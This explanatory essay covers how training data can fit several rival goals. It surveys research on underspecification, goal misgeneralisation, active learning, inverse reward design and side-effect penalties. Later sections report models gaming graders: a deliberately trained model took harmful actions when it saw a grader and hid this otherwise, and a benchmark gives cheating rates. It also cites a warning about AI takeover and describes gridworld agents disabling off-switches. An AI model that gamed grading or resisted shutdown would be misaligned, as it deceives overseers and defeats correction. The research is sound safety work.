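# Learning several rival hypotheses of an ambiguous training objective

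## When training data fit more than one goal

Most machine-learning systems learn a task from examples. A developer collects inputs with their correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until its outputs match those answers. But the examples cover only some situations, and several quite different rules may give the correct answer in all of them. Ordinary training produces one of these rules and gives no sign that there were others, which does no harm until the system receives inputs for which the rules give different answers. Some researchers instead try to learn several of the rules at once and delay choosing among them until there is enough information to choose.

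Suppose every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could label the whole collection perfectly by looking at either the animal or the background, but one that uses the background would label a cow in a desert "camel". *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this as its running example and also cites a medical one. In a well-known set of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung have already been treated with a thin chest drain. A network can score well by detecting drains, but it then does badly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

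A hypothesis is a function that fits the training data and might be what the trainer meant. The source data are the labelled examples on which all the hypotheses must agree, and an input unlike them is off-distribution. Grass and sand are spurious features because they predict the label in the source data but are not what the trainer meant. The correlation is complete when the spurious feature and the intended one always predict the same label in the source data, as they do for these cows and camels.

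### Why held-out data cannot decide

Lee and colleagues give the condition an exact form. Let F be the set of functions under consideration, for instance all those that a given network could compute. Let L(f) be the risk of a function f, meaning its average loss over the distribution that produced the source data. For a small number ε, the ε-optimal set is

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

Every function in this set generalises in the textbook sense, meaning that it does well on new examples from the same source as well as on the training examples. Underspecification means that the data are consistent with several such functions, which perform equally well on that source but differ on inputs from elsewhere.

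The usual way to compare two models is to hold back some labelled examples during training and score both models on them. That fails here. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0, a model's risk is its error rate. Two classifiers that each err on at most 1% of source inputs can disagree on at most 2% of them, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. A held-out sample from the same source will therefore give them nearly the same score, and more photographs from the same farms and dunes would not help. This limit does not apply off-distribution, where the animal classifier and the background classifier may disagree about every cow in the desert.

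Complete correlation is the extreme case. If a few of the source cows stood on sand, the animal classifier would score very slightly better than its rival, and the data would contain weak evidence of which classifier was intended.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, reach the same conclusion about held-out data and note that some published advice on model selection contradicts it. They argue that the missing information is about the task, and is often specific to it. A bird classifier should rely on shape and ignore the street or trees behind the bird, but colour or texture may be the right feature for classifying traffic signs or medical scans. A built-in preference for shape would improve the bird classifier but make a sign classifier worse, so no general-purpose preference can supply the missing information.

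Lee and colleagues conclude from this that when nothing in the source data favors one hypothesis in the set over another, one should spread one's confidence over as much of the set as possible. This is difficult in practice because the set is vast and most of the hypotheses in it are of no interest.

### Why repeated training tends to give the same answer

The easiest way to look for other hypotheses would be to train the same network again from a different random start. Early evidence suggested that this might work. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The models performed similarly on data from the training distribution, but their performance varied widely on data from outside it.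 Teney and colleagues recall that the surprising part was how common this effect was.

Runs that differ from one another may still have learned the same hypothesis, however, because neural networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature available. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), by Harshay Shah and colleagues, measured how strong it can be, using datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. A feature counted as simpler if a decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces to use it. Scrambling the simplest feature in the test data reduced the trained networks' performance to chance, while scrambling all the harder ones left it perfect. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all ignored every feature but the simplest, even when the datasets contained more of the harder features.

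These datasets were artificial because it is hard to say what counts as one feature in a real photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern systems. There is little doubt that the bias exists, and many researchers think it can also be useful. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that they credit it, as a kind of built-in Occam's razor, with helping neural networks generalise well. But how easy a feature is to learn has no particular connection with what the trainer intended, so a network meant to recognise camels may learn to recognise sand, which is easier.

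An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately so that their answers can be pooled, has the same problem. Lee and colleagues observe that each member has the same bias, so each tends towards the same simple function. But Teney and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li that attributes the success of ensembles to different networks learning different features. Probably both are right. When several features are about equally easy to learn, chance determines which ones each network learns, but when one is much easier than the rest, every network learns it. The second case is the dangerous one, because ten networks that all rely on the background will agree about the cow in the desert, and their agreement will look like confidence. This is why the methods of 2021 and 2022 add a term to the training loss that pushes the hypotheses apart.

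### From labels to goals

The hypotheses so far have been rules for labelling. The same ambiguity arises for systems that act, where the hypotheses are about the system's goal.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function defines the agent's goal by scoring states or actions. A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the expected return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Each reward function has its own Q-values, so the same action can be evaluated under different goals.

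If two reward functions give the same rewards at the same moments throughout the training environment, every policy earns the same return under both, and every action has the same Q-value. Further training in that environment therefore cannot favour one goal over the other.

CoinRun, a simple video game, is a very similar case. The player starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end were in practice the same goal. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place that the player could reach. If the coin is a few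 steps behind the agent, turning back has the higher Q-value under the coin goal, but running on has the higher Q-value under the goal of reaching the right-hand end. The agents generally ran on without the coin, though they avoided enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They contrast it with the more familiar failure in which an agent stops acting competently in a new setting. Goal misgeneralisation may be much worse, because the agent can use its skill to pursue the wrong goal, whereas an incompetent agent can do damage only by accident.

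The coin still had some effect on the agents. The researchers worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it on the way to the end of the level, and the real agents missed it somewhat less often. It also took further experiments to tell "move right" from "move towards a tall wall that faces left", which fits the training levels too. The behaviour did recur across random seeds, as one would expect if running right is much easier to learn than going for the coin.

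When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. Varying the training data can therefore help, but developers must know beforehand which correlation to break, and a few exceptions are not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

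In another of their mazes, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about yellow things or about lines, and nobody could work that out from the training levels.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this problem can arise even when the reward is correct, as it was in CoinRun, where the agent was rewarded only for collecting coins. It requires only that two settings of a network's parameters both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. The network's biases and some luck determine which one training produces. In an example outside games, they gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y −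 3, each with exactly two unknowns for the model to ask about. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before it gave the answer. The dialogues fitted both "ask for whatever you need to know" and "always ask something first" equally well.

### Earning the grade and doing the job

The ambiguity that currently causes the most concern is between earning high grades and helping people. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers and partly on tasks that a program checks. As long as these ratings and checks distinguish good work from bad, a model that aims for high grades behaves the same as one that aims to help.

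Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human ratings, based a warning on this ambiguity at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an account of the event for Forbes Australia, reports his view that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Field, he reasons that training gives models an incentive to score well on a task, which is different from teaching them to help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Wiblin's summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) adds that penalties for cheating sometimes produce more skilful cheating. The timing of a takeover is harder to establish than the ambiguity in training. The three-year estimate is Christiano's own judgement, and he says that no model or reference class supports a number.

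This case is harder than the cows and camels because the grade is what training rewards. "Get a high grade" therefore fits the training signal at least as well as any rival goal, and it fits better than "help" wherever the grader makes a mistake. If there are enough mistakes, the intended goal falls outside the ε-optimal set, and searching that set will not find it.

In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large model on many tasks whose checks it could cheat. In later tests with a visible grader, the model took seriously harmful actions to get a high score. In tests without one, it appeared well behaved, and ordinary evaluations gave little sign of the problem. The training had favoured cheating outright, so the experiment doesn't show which goal a model learns when the training data fit both equally well. It does show again that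 a test, like held-out data, can't reveal which goal a model has if both goals would lead to the same behaviour on it.

A low rate of cheating is welcome, but it is compatible with more than one goal, because a model that pursued the grade and expected to be caught would also rarely cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives figures from a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan. Over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers cheated 10% of the time or more.

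### What to do with several hypotheses

A developer with more than one hypothesis can choose among them, but this requires information from outside the source data. In the cows and camels example, the label of a single cow in the desert would be enough. The developer can also keep all the hypotheses and have the agent avoid doing badly under any of them. An agent unsure whether its goal is the coin or the far end of the level can look for a route on which both goals keep high Q-values, though this will be somewhat slower. It can also continue until the two goals first require different moves, then stop and ask a person which goal to pursue.

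## Asking when consistent hypotheses disagree, 1992 to 2017

The simplest way to use several hypotheses is to keep every one that fits the labelled data and ask for a new label wherever they disagree. This idea is older than the concern about AI systems learning the wrong goal. It comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. The usual aim was to save the person work.

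### Query by committee

In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed asking a teacher questions on which the parameter settings that fit the examples so far disagree. They call the set of all such settings the version space. Any new question divides it into settings that predict "yes" and settings that predict "no", and the answer eliminates one part. The best question divides the version space in half, because either answer then yields a full bit of information.

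Nobody can measure the version space of an interesting model, so Seung and colleagues sampled it. They trained an even number of students on the same data, drawing each at random from the version space. They then looked for an input that half the students classified as positive and half as negative, asked the teacher for its label, and retrained the students with that example added.

Their simplest test was a guessing game. The teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and each label tells the student whether some other number is higher or lower. The version space is the gap between the closest number known to be too low and the closest known to be too high. As the gap shrinks, more of the random examples fall outside it and teach the student nothing. After ten random examples the gap is still 1/6 wide on average, whereas ten questions, each in the middle of the gap, shrink it to 1/1,024.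 A committee gets closer to this ideal as it grows. Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for the perceptron, a simple one-layer classifier. With a committee, the error eventually fell exponentially with the number of questions, but with random examples it fell only in inverse proportion to the number of examples. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that a committee of two is enough for the exponential rate, provided that the information from its questions never falls below some fixed minimum.

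Seung and colleagues found their questions by screening random inputs until the committee disagreed, which takes longer as its members improve. When the objective is ambiguous, this screening can fail entirely. The animal classifier and the background classifier will never disagree on photographs like the original ones, so someone has to supply inputs on which they differ. The committee also needs members with different hypotheses. Seung and colleagues sampled theirs uniformly from the version space, but simplicity bias keeps ordinary training from doing the same.

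### "Knows what it knows"

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied learners that, unlike a committee, are not allowed to make mistakes while they learn. They named the framework KWIK, after the title, and were motivated by reinforcement learning, where a wrong belief can stop an agent from ever collecting the evidence against it.

In their example, an agent travels repeatedly across a small road network. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three known features. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent doesn't know this. On its first trip it takes the middle route, which costs 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit everything it saw on the way and imply that the top route would cost 14. An agent that adopts these weights will keep taking the middle route and never find out that the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner would recognize that the costs it has seen do not determine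 the cost of the top route, so it would have a reason to try it.

Li and colleagues define the learner's task as a game:

1. The learner and the environment both know the set of hypotheses H and an error tolerance ε. The environment secretly picks one hypothesis, h*, as the true one.
2. In each round the environment presents an input x. It may choose the most awkward input it can find.
3. The learner either gives an answer or outputs the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know".
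4. If the learner answers and is off from h*(x) by more than ε, it loses the whole game.
5. If it outputs ⊥, it sees the label for x, and the game goes on.

The learner must keep its chance of losing below some small δ. It must also limit how often it outputs ⊥, because otherwise it could win by never answering. The environment may present any input, so a guarantee of success does not depend on new inputs resembling old ones.

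With noise-free labels and a finite H, the learner can win with a simple strategy. It answers if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise outputs ⊥ and discards the hypotheses that the label contradicts. Suppose that every cow in the source data stands on grass behind a fence in a mostly green picture, and every camel stands on unfenced sand in a mostly yellow one. Four hypotheses fit these data, because the label might depend on the animal, the ground, the main colour or the fence. Suppose it depends on the animal, and the learner receives three new photographs.

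| New photograph | Animal | Ground | Colour | Fence | What the label "cow" removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on green grass, no fence | cow | cow | cow | camel | Fence |
| Cow on dry yellow grass | cow | cow | camel | | Colour |
| Cow in the desert | cow | camel | | | Ground |

The learner outputs ⊥ three times, and after that it can answer everything. It outputs ⊥ only when at least two remaining hypotheses give different answers. The label can match only one of those answers, so every ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis always survives, so the learner can output ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, which is three here. If the desert cow had come first, a single label would have removed all three rivals. The learner also ignores majorities. It outputs ⊥ for the first photograph even though three of the four hypotheses agree about it, because the fence could still be what matters.

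This safety can require many labels. If people label inconsistently, one label no longer rules anything out. Li and colleagues give a limit of (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) observations for estimating a single unknown probability, which is about 185 for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Some sets of hypotheses require many labels even without noise. One example is the set of rules of the form "all of these features must be present", built from n yes-or-no features. A learner that may guess can find the right rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) labels. With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need roughly a million labels.

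### When the true hypothesis is missing

Jessica Taylor presented KWIK learning to a general audience at the EA Global conference in 2016. She was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. The written version, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, says that the method works only for very simple classes of model and requires the true hypothesis to be in the set the learner considers, an assumption called realizability.

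When realizability fails, the learner cannot detect an error that all its hypotheses share. If the animal hypothesis is removed from the example above, the ground, colour and fence hypotheses all give "camel" for the cow in the desert, so the learner answers "camel" without asking. It can discover that its set is inadequate only if a label eliminates the last hypothesis, and it sees labels only where its hypotheses disagree. Taylor thought the true hypothesis would routinely be missing in real problems, because a system's hypotheses have to fit inside the system and the universe does not.

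Li and colleagues had left this case as an open problem. A later variant, agnostic KWIK learning, handles some of it. But *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) reports that the number of labels this variant needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses.

*Reliable prediction*, a wiki page by Taylor (jessicat, 2016), describes a learner with 100 "experts" that answers only when those with a good record nearly agree. She adds that guarantees for this kind of learner are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Neural networks are much more complicated than either.

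Taylor's own work at the time tried to weaken the realizability assumption. Let Q be the system's prior, which assigns a probability to every function f from inputs to labels before the system sees any data. Let P be the unknown prior that it ought to have had. The aim is for the system to do almost as well using Q as it would have done if it had known P. That is hopeless if the two can differ in any way at all, so she added a "grain of truth" assumption:

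Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

If k is 10, Q must give a probability of at least 5% to any function to which P gives 50%. Q is then a mixture in which P has weight 1/k and some other distribution has the rest. The system's beliefs therefore contain a correct component, but the system cannot identify it. The example above, with four equally weighted hypotheses of which one is certainly true, is a special case with k = 4.

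Under this assumption, Q gives any sequence of labels at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it. Over the system's whole lifetime, its predictions are therefore at most log₂ k bits of surprise worse than the ideal ones, which is ten bits for k = 1,024. But a bound on the total does not rule out a catastrophic mistake early on. In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor reported initial results suggesting that a system could do fairly well and also avoid catastrophes in at least some settings, and she described the work as unfinished. The assumption also still partly depends on realizability, since no value of k will help if Q gives the true function no weight.

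### Ambiguity in what people value

MIRI's researchers cared about these methods because they expected advanced systems to learn from examples what people want. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a training set in which outcomes with happy people get high ratings and outcomes with people suffering pointlessly get low ones. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, and a powerful system following that rule might build cheap animatronic figures. Nobody would have thought to include such figures in the data with a low rating. Soares concludes that a safe system must itself notice dimensions that may be relevant but on which it has no data and ask its operators about them.

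Soares illustrates the danger with an old story about a classifier trained to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on held-back photographs but failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks and those without had been taken on different days, one sunny and one cloudy, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness. The story is probably best treated as a fable, since its details vary. Soares puts the tanks on the cloudy day, others put them on the sunny day, and Taylor and colleagues describe a network sorting Soviet tanks from American ones. Taylor and colleagues also repeat a better-sourced anecdote from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to identify bugs on microscope slides. It learned to use the size of the bubbles in the slides, because the laboratory had prepared the slides for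 different bugs on different days.

Taylor and colleagues use the term inductive ambiguity identification for the general problem of training a system to detect when its data do little to settle how a new case should be classified, and to query a person only then. They considered several existing tools. Bayesian classifiers, which track uncertainty about their own parameters, could detect such cases if they had the right variables, such as one for how much light levels matter, but choosing those variables is difficult. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one about, say, 95% of the time, which is inadequate where a single error could be disastrous. Active learning mostly assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which would no longer hold once an enemy learned about the tank detector and started disguising tanks. KWIK learning avoids that assumption.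 If its set of hypotheses contains one about tank type and one about brightness, it outputs ⊥ for a bright picture of an American tank.

But a system could ask about endlessly many things. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and that asks whether the happy figures need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Each question concerns a real gap in the data, so the system can't decide which to ask first by counting gaps. It needs some idea of what people are likely to care about.

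### Questions that refine the wrong concept

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objects in *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (2015), a page on the wiki Arbital, that a learner can ask plenty of questions and still miss the ambiguity. He uses the version of the fable in which the tanks appear in sunshine. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the classifier would probably learn it first. It would then label bright pictures as tanks and dim ones as non-tanks, but be uncertain where the line falls. If it queries the user about the most uncertain cases, it might generate images of random pixels of medium brightness. The user, who has no idea what is going on, answers "not a tank" every time, and the classifier learns that a picture has to be quite bright to count as a tank.

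Each answer is correct and fits the intended and mistaken concepts equally well. Labeling a picture of a brightly lit forest with no tank would expose the mistake. But the classifier would not select that picture for labeling, because the picture is far from its decision boundary and it already classifies it with high confidence.

The guessing game used to demonstrate query by committee has this structure. All its hypotheses are thresholds on the same quantity, so the learner is exponentially fast only at locating a threshold. If the quantity is brightness and the teacher meant tanks, the learner quickly finds a precise brightness threshold and still has the wrong concept. Disagreement is still a useful signal, because a committee with one member that detects tanks and one that measures brightness would disagree about the empty sunny forest at once. The objection applies to committees whose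 members are all variants of one concept, and it shows that the hard part is getting the second concept into the committee.

Yudkowsky lists some ways to detect ambiguity in training data. One is to generate random instances of the learned concept and test whether another program can distinguish them from the real positive examples. If a system trained to recognize tanks has learned only brightness, for example, random bright pictures will look nothing like photographs of tanks, so the learned concept must have left something out. Another way is to block the concept the system has already learned and train it again. If it then learns a substantially different concept that also fits, the data were ambiguous.

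He did not say how to block a concept, and the approach has two foreseeable difficulties. A network forbidden to use brightness may use the length of the shadows, which gives it nearly the same information. And some other function will always fit a finite set of examples if it is allowed to be complicated enough, so finding one proves little unless it is also reasonably simple. Accordingly, Yudkowsky asks for more than one "simple-ish" boundary in his summary of the page. The methods of 2021 and 2022 made the suggestion usable on real networks.

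### Whether the difficulty is motivation

Paul Christiano replied on the same Arbital page that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on and predict what a human would say if shown a new image and two proposed classifications of it. The question would then be whether the system is motivated to ask for clarification when people would want it to, rather than whether it is good enough at induction.

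The part about capability has held up well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, written after the release of GPT-4, Matthew Barnett argued that the model was already pretty good at extracting preferences from human data. He added that he was not accusing MIRI of having expected AIs to misunderstand human values, and Soares had separated understanding from motivation in 2015. A system could understand what its makers intended and have no inclination to do it, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Soares also thought that a system with a good model of people might already have the information to tell that brains matter more than breezes, and that the difficulty was getting it to use that information in the right way.

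The answer to Christiano on Arbital was that his reply may assume knowledge the system has yet to learn. A system still using induction to learn what a "user" is and what a user wants cannot rely on that knowledge to settle each basic induction along the way. The next commenter accepted this point but added that earlier and easier inferences can guide later ones, though the designers must think hard about how this bootstrapping works and how far they can trust the lowest levels.

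The answer is decisive for an image classifier, which has no model of a user. It has less force against language models, which learn a great deal about people from text before developers train them to pursue anything. But the motivation to use that knowledge comes from the later training, where "ask when the user's meaning is unclear" and "ask when the grader rewards asking" may fit the same data. So Christiano was probably right to locate the difficulty in motivation, but developers have to teach motivation through ambiguous examples too. Comparing the outputs of several hypotheses has an advantage here, because the developer can find the disagreement without the system being motivated to reveal it.

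Christiano's own plan relied less on how a system generalises. Yudkowsky had worried that a burrito-making system's examples might all happen to be free of botulinum toxin without teaching the system that burritos must be. Christiano (2016) replied that he felt hopeless about getting a system to extend "burrito" to new cases as intended. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever an actual evaluation process would accept, given enough time. A learner rewarded by that process would do best to stick to things that are definitely burritos, so nobody would have to program the caution separately. Yudkowsky asked whether this presupposed a judge that the system could not take over and that knew about every poison. Christiano thought that depended on how strong the judge had to be. The plan would be practical if the judge needed to be only modestly more powerful than the system, because a judge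 that checks 1% of the output can put in 50 times as much effort as the system does. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough but was not certain, and he called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

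## Acting cautiously when the goal may be wrong, 2017 to 2020

Asking about a disagreement works only if someone is there to answer, and an agent often has to act before it can get an answer. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers developed two ways for a reinforcement-learning agent to act while its goal is in doubt. In the first, the agent works out which goals the designer might have meant and chooses a plan that does not turn out badly under any of them. In the second, it pursues the goal as written but tries not to change how well it could pursue other goals later, so that a correction can still help.

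### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

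Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. The robot should therefore consider the two equally likely. This is another case of underspecification, in which the hypotheses are reward functions.

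The inference works as follows. Let φ(ξ) list the features of a route ξ, such as how many cells of grass or lava it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the route's reward is w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, and let φ̃ be the average features of the routes a robot would take in the training environment if it followed them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a given function the better the resulting behaviour is by her true weights. Bayes' rule then gives

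P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's prior, and β reflects how good a designer the robot thinks Alice is. The exponential is larger for weights that give the training behaviour a high reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every function Alice could have written, so weights that reward all behaviour equally get no advantage. The robot's route in the training environment never crosses lava, whichever function it follows, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). The robot is therefore exactly as unsure about that weight as before it saw Alice's function.

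Z(w) is very hard to compute, because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each function Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either used a sample of those functions or had the robot infer the reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of the training behaviour.

### Planning for the worst case

A robot that maximised its average reward over the candidates would ignore this uncertainty, because it would in effect plan with the average weights. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A route across one lava cell takes 5 steps and a detour takes 9. The robot considers three weights for lava equally likely: −10, 0 and +10. The lava route's average reward is 5 and the detour's is 1, so the robot drives through the lava. In the worst case, the lava route's reward is −5 and the detour's is still 1.

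Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from the robot's beliefs and had it choose the route whose worst-case reward was highest:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ).

In a preliminary comparison, taking the worst weights separately at each step was safer. The suggested reason is that no single sample then had to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. The worst case also depends on what counts as zero. If staying at the start is worth zero under every candidate, the robot sets off only when some route beats staying put under all of them. Setting the zero at the average features of the training routes gave the best results, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

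The main experiment used small grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. In one version, two sensors were completely correlated during training, but in the test one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to the cell that both sensors identified as the target. In harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 noisy numbers describing each cell. Alice's reward came either from a linear fit to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain or from a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot avoided lava substantially better than a robot that followed the written reward literally. All methods did much worse with the classifier, because it could label a lava cell as a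 target before any planning began.

The cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. In the example above, it would avoid the unfamiliar terrain even if that terrain were gold, because it would still have to consider a weight of −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this and expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing it.

The robot's set of candidates must also include a function close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that this set can be larger than the set of functions the designer could have written, so it can include such a function even if Alice never thought of lava. But the candidates in Lavaland were all linear. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear function of those values would express what Alice wanted. This is the realizability problem that Taylor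 had raised about learners that ask questions.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does not require the true goal to be among the candidates. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct it when they see a mistake. A correction is enough if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot breaks an expensive machine. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal before it has been told what that goal is. AUP has the agent preserve its ability to pursue a range of other goals, in the hope that this will also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

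The attainable utility of a reward function is the best expected return that the agent could still get for it from its present situation. An auxiliary goal is a reward function that the agent does not pursue but whose attainable utility it tries not to change. Let Q_i(s,a) be the Q-value of action a in situation s for the i-th auxiliary goal, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing, or "no-op". Then

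penalty(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s,∅)

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · penalty(s,a) / scale(s).

The agent maximises R_AUP instead of R, the reward as written. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a proportion, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten doesn't change the penalty.

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, whose attainable utilities would be 50, 30 and 20 if it did nothing. Shoving a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck, changes them to 20, 25 and 21. The penalty is 30 + 5 + 1 = 36 and the scale is 100, so with λ at 0.67 the shove reduces the agent's reward by 0.24. Pushing the crate to one side, where the agent can retrieve it, might change each value by 1 and reduce the reward by 0.02. If this route to the goal is two steps longer and each step discounts a reward of 1 by a factor of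 0.996, the delay reduces the reward by less than 0.01. The agent therefore takes the longer route, even though neither R nor the auxiliary goals need to refer to crates.

### What to compare an action with

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. They also considered comparing the present with the starting state, but then an agent would be penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and might try to stop them. Another option was to compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, but that gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. For example, a robot whose task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt would collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.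 With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized once for the rescue, and later comparisons start with the vase intact.

The penalty also counts gains, even though nobody minds if an agent gets better at the correct goal, because counting them discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing will leave it unable to pursue any goal. Hiding from them would therefore raise the attainable utility of almost every auxiliary goal. Hiding would incur no penalty if only losses counted, but it incurs a large one when all changes count.

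Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, small grids in which an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell in four of the gridworlds and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. A hidden score subtracted 2 if the agent caused the side effect in question. Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The default settings were 30 auxiliary goals, λ = 0.67 and a discount of 0.996 per step.

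The full version of AUP, which had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead, passed all five tests. Turner and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent, with versions of AUP that each differed in one design choice, and with relative reachability, a method from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. They ran relative reachability with the never-acted baseline.

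| Test | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary agent |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | Ordinary agent |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Ordinary agent; relative reachability; AUP without a model, with the starting-state baseline, or penalising only losses |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability; AUP with the never-acted baseline |
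| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with the starting-state baseline |

The model-free version, which learned by trial and error and could not look ahead, failed the off-switch test because shutdown was delayed. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch before being shut down. The penalty for disabling it at once was based on a comparison with waiting one step and then pursuing each auxiliary goal as well as possible, which would usually mean disabling the switch on the second step. The two futures were almost the same, so the penalty was small. For a single auxiliary goal of staying switched on, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of just 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 250 at their setting. The full version corrects this by comparing "act, then wait several steps" with "wait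 throughout".

Raising λ does not fix the model-free version, which left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal cell ends the episode and reduces every attainable utility to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent nets 1 − λ. With λ above 1, that is a loss, so the agent never finishes any task that ends this way.

### A larger test

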